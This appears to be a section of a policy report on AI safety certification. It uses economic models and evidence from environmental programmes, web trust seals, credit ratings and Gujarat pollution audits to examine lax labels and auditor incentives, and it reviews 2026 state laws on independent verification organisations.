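A government can offer members benefits besides a good reputation, such as fewer inspections or exemptions from rules. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash (2008) find that programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attract fewer members when they offer these rewards, although one would expect them to attract more. They begin by comparing three of the programmes.

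| | 33/50 | Performance Track | Project XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it took to join | A short letter promising to cut any of 17 chemicals by any amount | A 29-page application, an independently assessed management system and a clean legal record | Negotiations with regulators and local groups, lasting 26 months on average |
| Main reward | A certificate of appreciation | Publicity, fewer routine inspections and minor exemptions | Waivers from specific environmental rules |
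| Participants | About 1,300 | 533 | About 50 |

Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the risk the agency takes. If it excuses a company from a rule and the company then causes an accident, the agency has to answer to legislators and the press. It therefore demands more proof before granting larger rewards, and the extra demands deter more firms than the extra rewards attract.

A Project XL waiver is estimated to have saved the chipmaker Intel several million dollars, because the company no longer needed a new permit every time it changed its manufacturing process. But an early study of 11 projects put the average cost of a proposal at about $350,000, and applicants couldn't be sure of approval. Performance Track was cheaper to enter, but its main exemptions were worth only about $1,350 a year to each facility by the agency's own estimate.

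The agency drew criticism even with strict entry requirements. Its inspector general found that some Performance Track members had worse records than their sector's average, and environmental groups attacked each proposal to extend the rewards.

Three programmes can't establish a general rule, especially as they differed in much besides strictness. The 33/50 programme asked companies for a promise about chemicals they already had to report, and the agency wrote to thousands of them. But the comparison shows why membership is a poor measure of a programme. The agency never checked whether individual 33/50 participants kept their promises, and as many as 40% received a certificate for a commitment too vague to quantify.

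A government that offered AI developers a substantial benefit for joining a safety club, such as protection from lawsuits, would probably face the same pressure. If a certified model helped someone carry out an attack, the officials who had granted the protection would have to defend that decision. They would therefore have good reason to make entry slow and demanding, and small developers might decide not to apply.

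### Clubs and commitments in AI

AI developers have made joint safety promises since 2023. Three of the best-known arrangements have some features of a club, but none began with all of them.

| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | Frontier Model Forum (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Eight promises, including testing before release and protecting models from theft | Publish a safety framework and set thresholds for intolerable risk | Develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety |
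| Monitoring | No appointed auditor | No appointed auditor | No certification of members' models |
| Benefit | Publicity | Publicity | Shared research and information about threats |
| Sanction | Embarrassment | Embarrassment | At most, loss of membership |

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, and the number had risen to 16 a year later. A company that stayed out missed some good publicity, but no benefit that buyers were known to pay for. The commitments were also broad enough that a company could keep its promise to test its models whether the tests were thorough or brief.

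Outside researchers supplied some of the missing monitoring. In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had made public about each promise, and the average company earned about half of the available marks. As with the transparency index, a low score doesn't show that a company broke a promise, but a club with auditors could have checked whether it had.

The Seoul commitments, which 16 companies signed at first, went further on paper. The companies agreed to say in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds, much as chemical companies chose their own targets under Responsible Care, so one could tolerate far more risk than another and still keep the promise. Many did at least write something down that outsiders can compare.

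The Frontier Model Forum is closest to a club in the economic sense. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It can turn companies away, and outsiders may not have the information its members share about weaknesses and threats. Groups like this tend to form most easily, because a few large companies have the most to lose if an accident damages the whole industry's reputation.

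But withholding information about threats is an awkward punishment. If members expel a developer for neglecting its safety work, the developer most likely to need warnings about new attacks would stop receiving them, and the people harmed might be its users or strangers. Taking away a mark that buyers pay for avoids this problem, because it costs the careless developer money without making its system less safe.

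## Loose labels that unsafe developers can obtain

Buyers pay for a club's mark because shirkers rarely get it. Other marks are much easier to get because they are lax or coarse. A **lax label** is often false, because its examiner calls systems safe after checks that most unsafe ones would pass. A **coarse label** is true but covers only part of what buyers want to know. For example, it might state only that an outside firm tested the system for data leaks in March.

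The basic club standard in the last section was coarse but honestly checked, and 45% of developers did the work it required. A lax label gives developers little reason to do any work.

A coarse label can become a lax one when readers expect too much of it. Suppose a buyer takes the leak-test label to mean that the system is safe in general. A system that leaks nothing but will help anyone plan a cyberattack always gets the label, so under the buyer's interpretation, the label has a false-pass rate of 1 for such systems.

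### What a lax label does to investment

Suppose a label in the running example costs 2 to apply for and passes 80% of unsafe applicants. If all buyers reason correctly, shirkers apply until the label is worth only 2.5, because an 80% chance of getting 2.5 just covers the cost of applying. A safe developer then has 0.5 left after paying to apply, which is the cutoff from the earlier formula. Only 0.25% of developers can make their systems safe for 0.5 or less. About 10% of developers carry the label, and one in forty of those is safe.

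A label like this does almost no good and little harm when buyers know that unsafe developers can obtain it. It becomes harmful when some buyers don't know this and trust the label.

Suppose half the buyers take the label at face value and pay 100 more for any system that carries it, while the other half still reason correctly. The label is now worth a little over 50 on average. Even a developer that doesn't invest in safety has an 80% chance of getting the label, so it expects to earn more than 40 from an application that costs 2. Every developer therefore applies, and about 81% get the label. Investing in safety raises the chance to 100%, which is worth about 10.7, so about 5% of developers invest. Fewer than 7% of labelled systems are safe.

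More developers invest than when nobody was fooled, but at the trusting buyers' expense. Each of these buyers pays 100 for a label worth less than 7 on average, and most of the money goes to shirkers.

### How a lax label weakens a strict club

The strict club's examination costs 25 and passes one shirker in five. If the club is added and each developer can use only one of the two schemes, no safe developer carries the loose label. Half the buyers realise this, while the other half still trust the label. The label is then worth 50, so a shirker expects to earn 40 from it, or 38 after paying to apply.

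A developer that doesn't invest in safety earns nothing without the label and 38 with it. A club member keeps 75 minus its safety cost, so only developers with costs up to 37 now join. The share that invests falls from 37.5% to 18.5%.

| Schemes available | Share of developers that invest | Share of labelled systems that are safe | Net gain to society, averaged over all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
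| Lax label, all buyers reason correctly | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| Lax label, half the buyers trust it | 5.3% | 6.6% | 5.7 |
| Strict club only | 37.5% | No label | 32.8 |
| Strict club and lax label, half the buyers trust the label | 18.5% | 0% | 18.1 |

The club's mark is still accurate and still worth 100, and informed buyers can easily tell it from the label. Letting developers hold both marks wouldn't help, because a club member gains nothing by adding the label and a shirker could still get it.

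The damage depends on how many buyers trust the label. If one in ten trusted it, a shirker would earn 6 from it, and 34.5% of developers would still join the club. If more than about three-quarters did, even safe developers would leave the club, because they would earn nearly as much from the label as from membership, at a fraction of the cost.

### Online trust seals

Websites in the early 2000s often displayed a "trust" seal on their registration or checkout pages to reassure visitors. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices and revoked two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

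Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software entered a new email address into each form it found on a website and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, matched these results to the seal issuers' membership lists for about half a million of the most popular sites.

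| | Sites | Share that SiteAdvisor's data marked as untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Popularity and type of web address did not explain the difference. The difference shrank but remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

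This is worse than the running example predicts for a lax label with no strict club beside it. In the example, safe developers always pass and have as much reason to apply as shirkers, so labelled systems are never less safe than unlabelled ones. But on the web, sites that people already trusted presumably needed a seal less than dubious sites did.

BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its apparent advantage rests on only three bad sites out of 287 and is not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or forms, the estimate is reversed. The strict checks also caused a backlog. BBBOnLine's website reported only 631 certificates at the time of the study, and BBBOnLine later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

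TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study by calling its process rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures are weak evidence of rigor without details of which applicants failed and what the others changed.

A better defence of TRUSTe is that its seal was about privacy policies. Its rules did not limit how many emails members could send or stop them from bundling adware with their downloads. One member offered "free" gifts, and giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week from many different senders. The member's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses this way. The seal may therefore have been accurate about privacy policies and misleading only because many visitors took it as a general endorsement. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

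Hundreds of firms kept renewing their TRUSTe seals, although each could have measured the effect on sales by showing the seal to only some visitors, so the seal was probably profitable. Edelman suggests that this was possible because some users learn slowly and others never learn. The first members were reputable companies, whose good name gave the seal a value that later members could exploit. Across all members, not just those among the most popular sites, none of the 28 certified sites was untrustworthy in January 1998, but 1.8% were by January 2000 and 3.4% by January 2006. Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour, so the trend could be wrong if many sites had changed.

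Some evidence suggests that investors are slow to see through claims about AI as well. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, scored Chinese listed companies on how strongly their reports and presentations promoted AI. The scores did not predict later investment in AI, as measured by patents, intangible assets and pay for technical staff. Shares in the companies with the most inflated claims did unusually well for three to six months after disclosure and unusually badly over the next six months. The study is a preprint that relied on an AI model to judge how exaggerated the presentations were, and it is only loosely relevant to safety labels because it examined claims about capability.

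### True claims that leave out the bad news

A company can mislead people without a false label. The cruise line Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only three of its 26 ships. All three served Alaska, where the law was strictest. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) uses this example and defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad.

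They also describe an American government programme that let electricity companies report cuts in greenhouse gases from individual projects without reporting their total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participating companies reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and the companies that stayed out reduced theirs.

Lyon and Maxwell model what happens when someone punishes a firm for announcing its successes and hiding its failures. A firm has two activities, and each turns out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not learn how each one went, and can withhold what he knows but cannot lie. If he announces one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates and, if it can prove that he hid a failure, runs a campaign that costs the firm money.

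If there is no activist, a manager who knows of one success and one failure announces the success and hides the failure, whatever the firm's reputation.

In an invented example, each success adds 100 to the firm's value and a failure adds nothing. Managers have a 50% chance of learning each outcome, and hiding a failure behind a success brings an expected penalty of 40. Investors expect 90% of a well-regarded firm's activities to succeed, but only 30% of a poorly regarded firm's. The table shows what each firm would be worth, given what investors expect it to do.

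| What the manager reveals | Well-regarded firm | Poorly regarded firm |
|---|---|---|
| The success and the failure | 100 | 100 |
| Only the success | 190 − 40 = 150 | 130 − 40 = 90 |
| Nothing | 155 | 35 |

The poorly regarded firm now reveals everything, because investors already expected it to fail. Admitting a failure does it little harm, and it badly wants them to hear about the success. The well-regarded firm says nothing, because investors assume that it is probably doing well and that its manager may not have the results yet. They therefore value it more highly when it stays silent than they would if it reported honestly.

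The activist has stopped both firms from greenwashing, but the public now learns less from one of them than it did before, because the activist punishes selective claims and not silence. A campaign that also punished silence could have a different result.

An AI developer could face the same choice. If it publishes a safety report with a gap, critics will attack the gap, while a rival that publishes nothing gives them less to criticize.

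Staying silent helps a manager in this model, as in Dye's, only because the manager might not know the answer. If investors knew that the well-regarded firm learned 99% of its outcomes, silence would be worth about 17, and a manager with one success and one failure would reveal both about seven times in eight. Similarly, a company known to measure its pollution can't plausibly claim ignorance, which Lyon and Maxwell see as a reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems such as ISO 14001, even if the systems do nothing directly for the environment.

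The evidence for the model is suggestive. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, large oil companies doubled the space for environmental matters in their annual reports, which fits the prediction that risky firms disclose more under scrutiny. But a longer section on the environment may not contain more bad news. According to the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, a summary of later research by Lyon, growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash. Many AI developers are growing, seeking such approval, or both.

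### When a coarse label helps

An incomplete label can still be useful to people who know how to interpret it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* with 330 people recruited online. Each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in images, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

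Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones, because a system can do well on a benchmark and fail elsewhere. A low score therefore always meant that a system was bad, but a high score didn't guarantee that it was good.

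The middle columns of this table follow from the design, and the last column gives the measured effect of showing the scores. Each task had ten decisions and was worth up to 300 coins.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance if picked from those with high scores | Extra coins earned per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
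| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

The middle row shows how much a partial label can help. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so they would do worse by picking a system blindly and better by picking one with a high score. In practice, people who saw scores and faced six bad systems did about as well as people who saw no scores and faced only three.

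With the scores, people handed about as many decisions to AI as before but chose better systems. When nine in ten systems were bad, most of the high scores belonged to bad systems, so the label helped little.

A final group of 30 people also had nine bad systems, but they could always identify the good one because they saw the quality of each system's training data as well as its accuracy. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. Delegating every decision would have earned them about 810 coins on average, but they earned 147 fewer because they trusted themselves too often. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but the experiment can't show which of these is responsible. If real buyers behave the same way, even a perfect certificate may increase a good developer's sales less than expected.

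The experiment doesn't support loose labels. Every score was truthful, and every system in those groups had one, so a bad seller couldn't buy a better score or hide a poor one. Prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so the results can't show whether developers would have invested more. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which buyers of AI safety usually don't.

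### What present AI marks attest

A buyer comparing AI companies today may see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate or a safety framework the company wrote itself, and each is evidence of something quite different.

| Mark | What it attests | What an unsafe developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A process for managing the organisation's AI work | Follow the process and release an unsafe model |
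| AIUC-1 certificate | Test results and documents for a particular AI agent | Certify a different agent from the one a customer uses |
| Self-published safety framework | A promise about future conduct | Publish the promise and break it |

**ISO/IEC 42001** is a standard for AI management systems, and accredited bodies certify companies against it. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system and not the behaviour of AI agents. The label is too coarse to prove to a buyer that a particular model is safe.

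A label that certifies only a process can still be useful. ISO 14001 certifies a process for environmental management, and the facilities that held it seem to have broken fewer rules. A company with a working system for finding its own AI risks would also find it harder to claim it didn't know about them, so its silence about those risks should worry buyers more.

**AIUC-1** comes closer to certifying behaviour. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the applicant fix gaps in its practices, then tests the agent for faults such as leaking data, misusing its tools and obeying malicious instructions (prompt injection), and an audit follows. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to carry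 out these audits, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

On paper, this standard is far more demanding than TRUSTe's seal, but it has two weaknesses in what it covers. Zeltser notes that an applicant can satisfy some requirements on safety and on harm to society with documents alone. These categories call for the most judgement, and they include much of what matters to people who never bought the product. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because a vague answer usually means that it didn't cover what they will be using.

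Marketing can hide these limits. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the certificate as a way for organisations to show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in real businesses. A buyer who read only that would probably expect the certificate to cover more than the test results of a single agent.

**Self-published safety frameworks** have the weakest checks, because a company can publish one without passing any examination. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it as a form of "AI washing", the AI equivalent of greenwashing. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common such pledges are.

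Even a sincere promise depends on people whom the company can reassign. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who argue for outside certification, point out that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. A company can make such changes without revising its published framework.

A framework's value therefore depends largely on how specific its wording is. Nobody can catch a developer breaking a promise to "take safety seriously", but a journalist or a former employee might catch it breaking a promise not to release any model that exceeds a stated score on a named test until an outside firm has checked the safeguards.

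## Who pays the certifier, and what that does to the verdict

So far, this report has assumed that the certifier's false-pass rate is fixed and that the certifier reports whatever it finds. Real certifiers choose how hard to look and what to publish, and the applicant is usually paying them.

### What a monopoly certifier reveals

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies a certifier that has no competitors and can learn the quality of any product for free. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule that it must then follow. It can't lie, but it can choose to disclose very little.

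Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the certifier publishes the exact quality of every product it examines, its most profitable fee is 25. Half the firms pay, so it earns 12.5 per firm in the market. If it publishes only a list of the firms that paid, it can charge almost 50. Buyers pay 50 for a listed product, which is the average quality of all products, and suspect that an unlisted one is worthless. Every firm therefore pays, and the certifier earns almost four times as much by revealing nothing about quality.

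The answer changes a little if some products are worse than useless to buyers. If quality runs from −50 to 100, a list open to everyone would have an average quality of 25, so the certifier could charge only 25. If it excludes products below zero, the average rises to 50. Two-thirds of firms then pay a fee of 50, which brings in about 33 per firm across all firms. Setting the bar any higher would reduce the certifier's income, so buyers learn from the most profitable certificate only that a product met a minimum.

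Quality is fixed in Lizzeri's model, but a monopoly certifier would also be a problem in the running example, where developers choose whether to invest. If the examination costs the certifier nothing, all of k is income, and the certifier earns most by charging 50. The 25% of developers with costs up to 50 then invest and apply, whereas 50% would invest if the examination were free and perfect. At a fee of 50, shirkers don't apply even if the examination would pass half of them, so the certifier has no reason to pay for a more accurate one.

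Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But he assumed that certifiers cannot lie and that clients must decide whether to buy a verdict before seeing it.

### When clients shop for a verdict

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds and other debts by how likely the issuer is to repay, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this business. In the model, an agency forms a private view of an investment and offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Some investors take ratings at face value, and others allow for the agency's incentives.

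An agency that sees a bad investment can offer a bad rating, which the issuer won't buy, or a good one, which it will. The agency is honest if

p × R ≥ F,

where F is the fee for a good rating, p is the probability that the public later catches the agency giving a rating it knew to be wrong, and R is the future profit it would then lose, in today's money.

Suppose an AI certifier makes a profit of 2 a year, and money next year is worth 90% of money now. Its future profits are worth 18 today, and it would lose them all if it were caught giving a wrong pass. An unsafe developer offers a fee of 1 for a pass. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the certifier's expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the fee, so it refuses. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only 0.18, so it sells the pass.

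A boom gives a certifier more reason to pass unsafe developers, because each pass brings in another payment but the certifier can lose its reputation only once. Suppose that the certifier's reputation is worth 18, that 15 unsafe developers arrive in the same year, each offering 1 for a pass, and that each wrong pass has an independent 10% chance of being discovered. If the certifier passes all of them, it earns 15. The chance that at least one wrong pass is discovered is about 79%, so the expected loss is 14.3, which is less than the certifier earns. Bolton and colleagues likewise predict inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to damage a rating agency's reputation.

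Competition can make matters worse. If a second certifier takes half of the business, the first has only 9 to lose. With a 10% chance of discovery, its expected loss from selling a pass is now 0.9 and its gain is 1, so it sells the pass it would previously have refused. Clients can also shop around, which lowers the standard even if every certifier is honest. If each examination independently passes one shirker in five, a shirker that tries three certifiers and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of a pass.

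Payment on success also removes the deterrent that made certification work in the running example. When developers had to pay the examination fee of 25 in advance, shirkers stayed out because they would lose the fee if they failed, and 37.5% of developers invested in safety. If developers pay the 25 only when they pass, every shirker applies. Suppose that a quarter of developers have invested. The certificate is then worth 62.5, or 37.5 after the fee, and investing raises a developer's chance of getting it from 20% to 100%. Investing is therefore worth 30, so only 15% of developers would invest. With 15% investing, the certificate is worth about 47, so fewer than 9% would invest, and the share keeps falling until nobody invests.

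Bolton and colleagues recommend both that clients pay before they know the rating and that every rating be published, so that clients cannot hide the bad ones.

These rules still leave the client free to hire a different certifier next year. Suppose a certifier has several equally valuable clients, all of whom pay in advance, and a client that fails takes its future business elsewhere. The certifier loses that client's share of its profits if it fails the client, but risks all of its profits if it wrongly passes it. It is therefore honest only if the chance of discovery is at least as large as the client's share of its business. That chance must be at least 2% for a certifier with 50 clients and 20% for one with five. Frontier AI has few large developers, so each would probably account for a large share of a specialist auditor's income.

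### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

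About half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants (a back-check). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

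Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors were passing almost nine in ten of the plants that should have failed, which is worse than the loose label in the last section.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so it was not simply the result of selecting more honest auditors. Plants cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

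The second result matters more for certification because it connects the auditor's incentives to what the audited firm does. Few studies of certification can show this, since firms usually choose whether to take part. But the experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment or back-checks would have worked without the other.

AI audits would also be harder to back-check. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the readings, but two competent, honest auditors might disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and the model may have changed between their visits. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, so an honest audit had consequences that a voluntary certificate might not.

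### From regulatory markets to statutes

Under the main proposals for AI certification, developers would choose and pay the bodies that judge them, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. A government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, "private governance", in which developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from a legal research institute, traces how these ideas led to model legislation by the nonprofit Fathom.

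Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government sets the goals, and each IVO writes technical criteria and checks the models of developers that volunteer. A model that passes earns a seal, and a state can add legal protection to encourage developers to take part.

In the running example, legal protection for certified developers can weaken the incentive to invest. Without it, an average liability of 50 for harm to outsiders leads a quarter of developers to invest, even when buyers are uninformed. If a lax certifier passes everyone and a pass cancels the liability, no developer invests. Even a better examination may no longer deter shirkers, because protection makes a pass more valuable to them. The examination that cost 25 and passed one shirker in five kept shirkers out when a pass was worth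 100. With protection, a pass is worth 150 to a shirker, so a 20% chance of getting one is worth 30 and shirkers apply again. The false-pass rate would have to fall below one in six to keep them out.

California considered this kind of protection and dropped it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill had the state's attorney general designate the certifiers. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

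The governor signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The law doesn't create a certificate or require developers to use an IVO. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses market rates, but the payment terms can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive.

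The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit needed for compliance with California's AI laws must first join a state register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable pay from the company under audit doesn't count as such an interest. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with that company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individual auditors from doing so only while they are taking part in the audit.

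Auditors join the register by supplying information that includes their methods and any accreditations. They don't have to pass a test, so registration is weak evidence of their quality. The state must publish a statement that it doesn't endorse them, but readers may overlook it.

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), passed that spring, creates a pilot scheme in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs from July 2027. The pilot ends in June 2030. A developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but not when the state brings a case. It loses this benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. The legislature then replaced this part of the act with "substantially similar provisions" in a second bill, according to Connecticut Office of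 Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

| | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government |
| Fathom's model | Developer | Typically the developer | Government |
| SB 813 | Developer, by default | Developer may pay, but not by result | Government Operations Agency |
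| AB 1405 | Company under audit, by default | Company under audit may pay a reasonable fee | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut's pilot (first act) | Developer, from up to five | No rule | Commissioner of Consumer Protection |

California has adopted half of what Bolton and colleagues recommended. SB 813 bans payment by result, but neither it nor AB 1405 requires auditors to publish their verdicts. Under AB 1405, auditors report to the company they audit, and the annual reports that SB 813 requires from IVOs cover methods, funding and governance rather than findings. A developer could therefore commission several audits and mention only the one it liked. Connecticut requires developers to take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public", which might prevent this if the department interprets it strictly.

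### Do the replies answer the objection?

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares independent verification organizations (IVOs) to the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies, and an agency that refused a top rating could lose the business to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were penalized roughly a decade later, and the penalties never threatened their survival. He adds that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

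Scholl also points out that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could penalise a developer without giving it up as a client. In Fathom's version, an IVO's only serious sanction is to withdraw verification, which cuts off its own income.

Fathom replies that the government would revoke the licence of any IVO that failed to stay independent. In the rating model, the threat of losing a licence works like that of losing a reputation, so it depends on the chance of discovery. For a certifier with five equal clients, that chance must be 20% to deter a wrong pass. If public failures expose only 1% of wrong passes, the government would have to recheck about one pass in five and catch every error in those it rechecked.

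Neither state's law requires such rechecks. Connecticut's pilot comes closest to judging IVOs by their results, because the commissioner can remove one if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in its methods. That ground applies only after someone has been hurt. California's law requires the agency to consider misconduct such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity when it writes its suspension procedures. With at most five IVOs in Connecticut, officials might also hesitate to remove one, just as governments have hesitated to put a large accounting firm out of business.

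Another defence is for the government, not the IVO, to decide what counts as safe, which would give an IVO less room to please its clients because it couldn't lower the target. But the laws mostly leave this part of the proposal out. In Connecticut's first act, each would-be IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, and then agrees its scope and minimum standards with the department. California's agency sets criteria for verifiers, but SB 813 doesn't require it to set an acceptable level of risk for models.

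Fathom's strongest argument is that private specialists can revise their tests faster than a legislature can revise a law, and that governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. This is a good reason to use private examiners, but not to let developers choose them, since Gujarat's auditors were private under both systems.

### Evaluators that take no fees

Some of the best-known AI evaluators avoid the payment problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access and computing credits. Government institutes rely on public money. Fathom would not be an IVO itself, but it has an interest in whether people trust IVOs. It says philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no corporate donations, including from AI developers.

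An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs access to their models, and a developer that dislikes a report can be slower to grant access next time. Deeper access often comes with a confidential contract, which gives the developer more influence. The rating model applies here too, with lost access in place of the lost fee. Losing one of five developers would be as serious for a charity as for a business, because the charity's work and grants depend on having models to test.

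California's two laws do little about this. Neither gives auditors any right of access. AB 1405 usefully requires them to record any important gaps in the access they had, but the record goes to the company that refused the access.

### Other ways to pay

The Gujarat result suggests that developers should neither pay their auditors directly nor choose them. Making only one of these changes would achieve much less. If all developers paid into a common fund but still chose their auditors, an auditor would have as much reason to please them as before.

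| Arrangement | What an examiner loses by failing a client | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays only for a pass | The fee and future business | Rewards leniency directly |
| Developer chooses and pays in advance | Future business | Developer can switch examiners |
| Common fund pays, developer chooses | Future business | Developer can switch examiners |
| Common fund pays, government assigns | Nothing | No reward for careful work unless someone checks it |
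| Compulsory insurance | A premium, but also the expected claims | Weak when claims are rare, capped or hard to trace |

Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods. This criticism is fair if IVOs have no other way to compete, but a government could assign more work to those that did best in back-checks, so that they competed on accuracy rather than on pleasing developers. Gujarat's accuracy payments were a simple form of this. The larger problem for AI is that there may be too few qualified auditors without ties to a developer for random assignment to help much.

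LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer that assesses its risk, but an insurer that wrongly treated an unsafe developer as safe would have to pay for the resulting harm, whereas an IVO that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

Suppose every developer must insure against harm to outsiders, which averages 50 for an unsafe system and nothing for a safe one. If a quarter of developers are safe and insurers can't tell which, the average premium is 37.5. An insurer that can accurately inspect a developer for 5 can win the safe ones from its rivals by offering them cover for little more than that, so it gains from inspecting, unlike the insurers in Bauer's model. An unsafe developer would pay 50 and a safe one 5, so developers that could become safe for up to 45 would invest in safety even if buyers never saw a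 certificate. Premiums would therefore fund the verification, and insurance would also narrow the external-harm gap.

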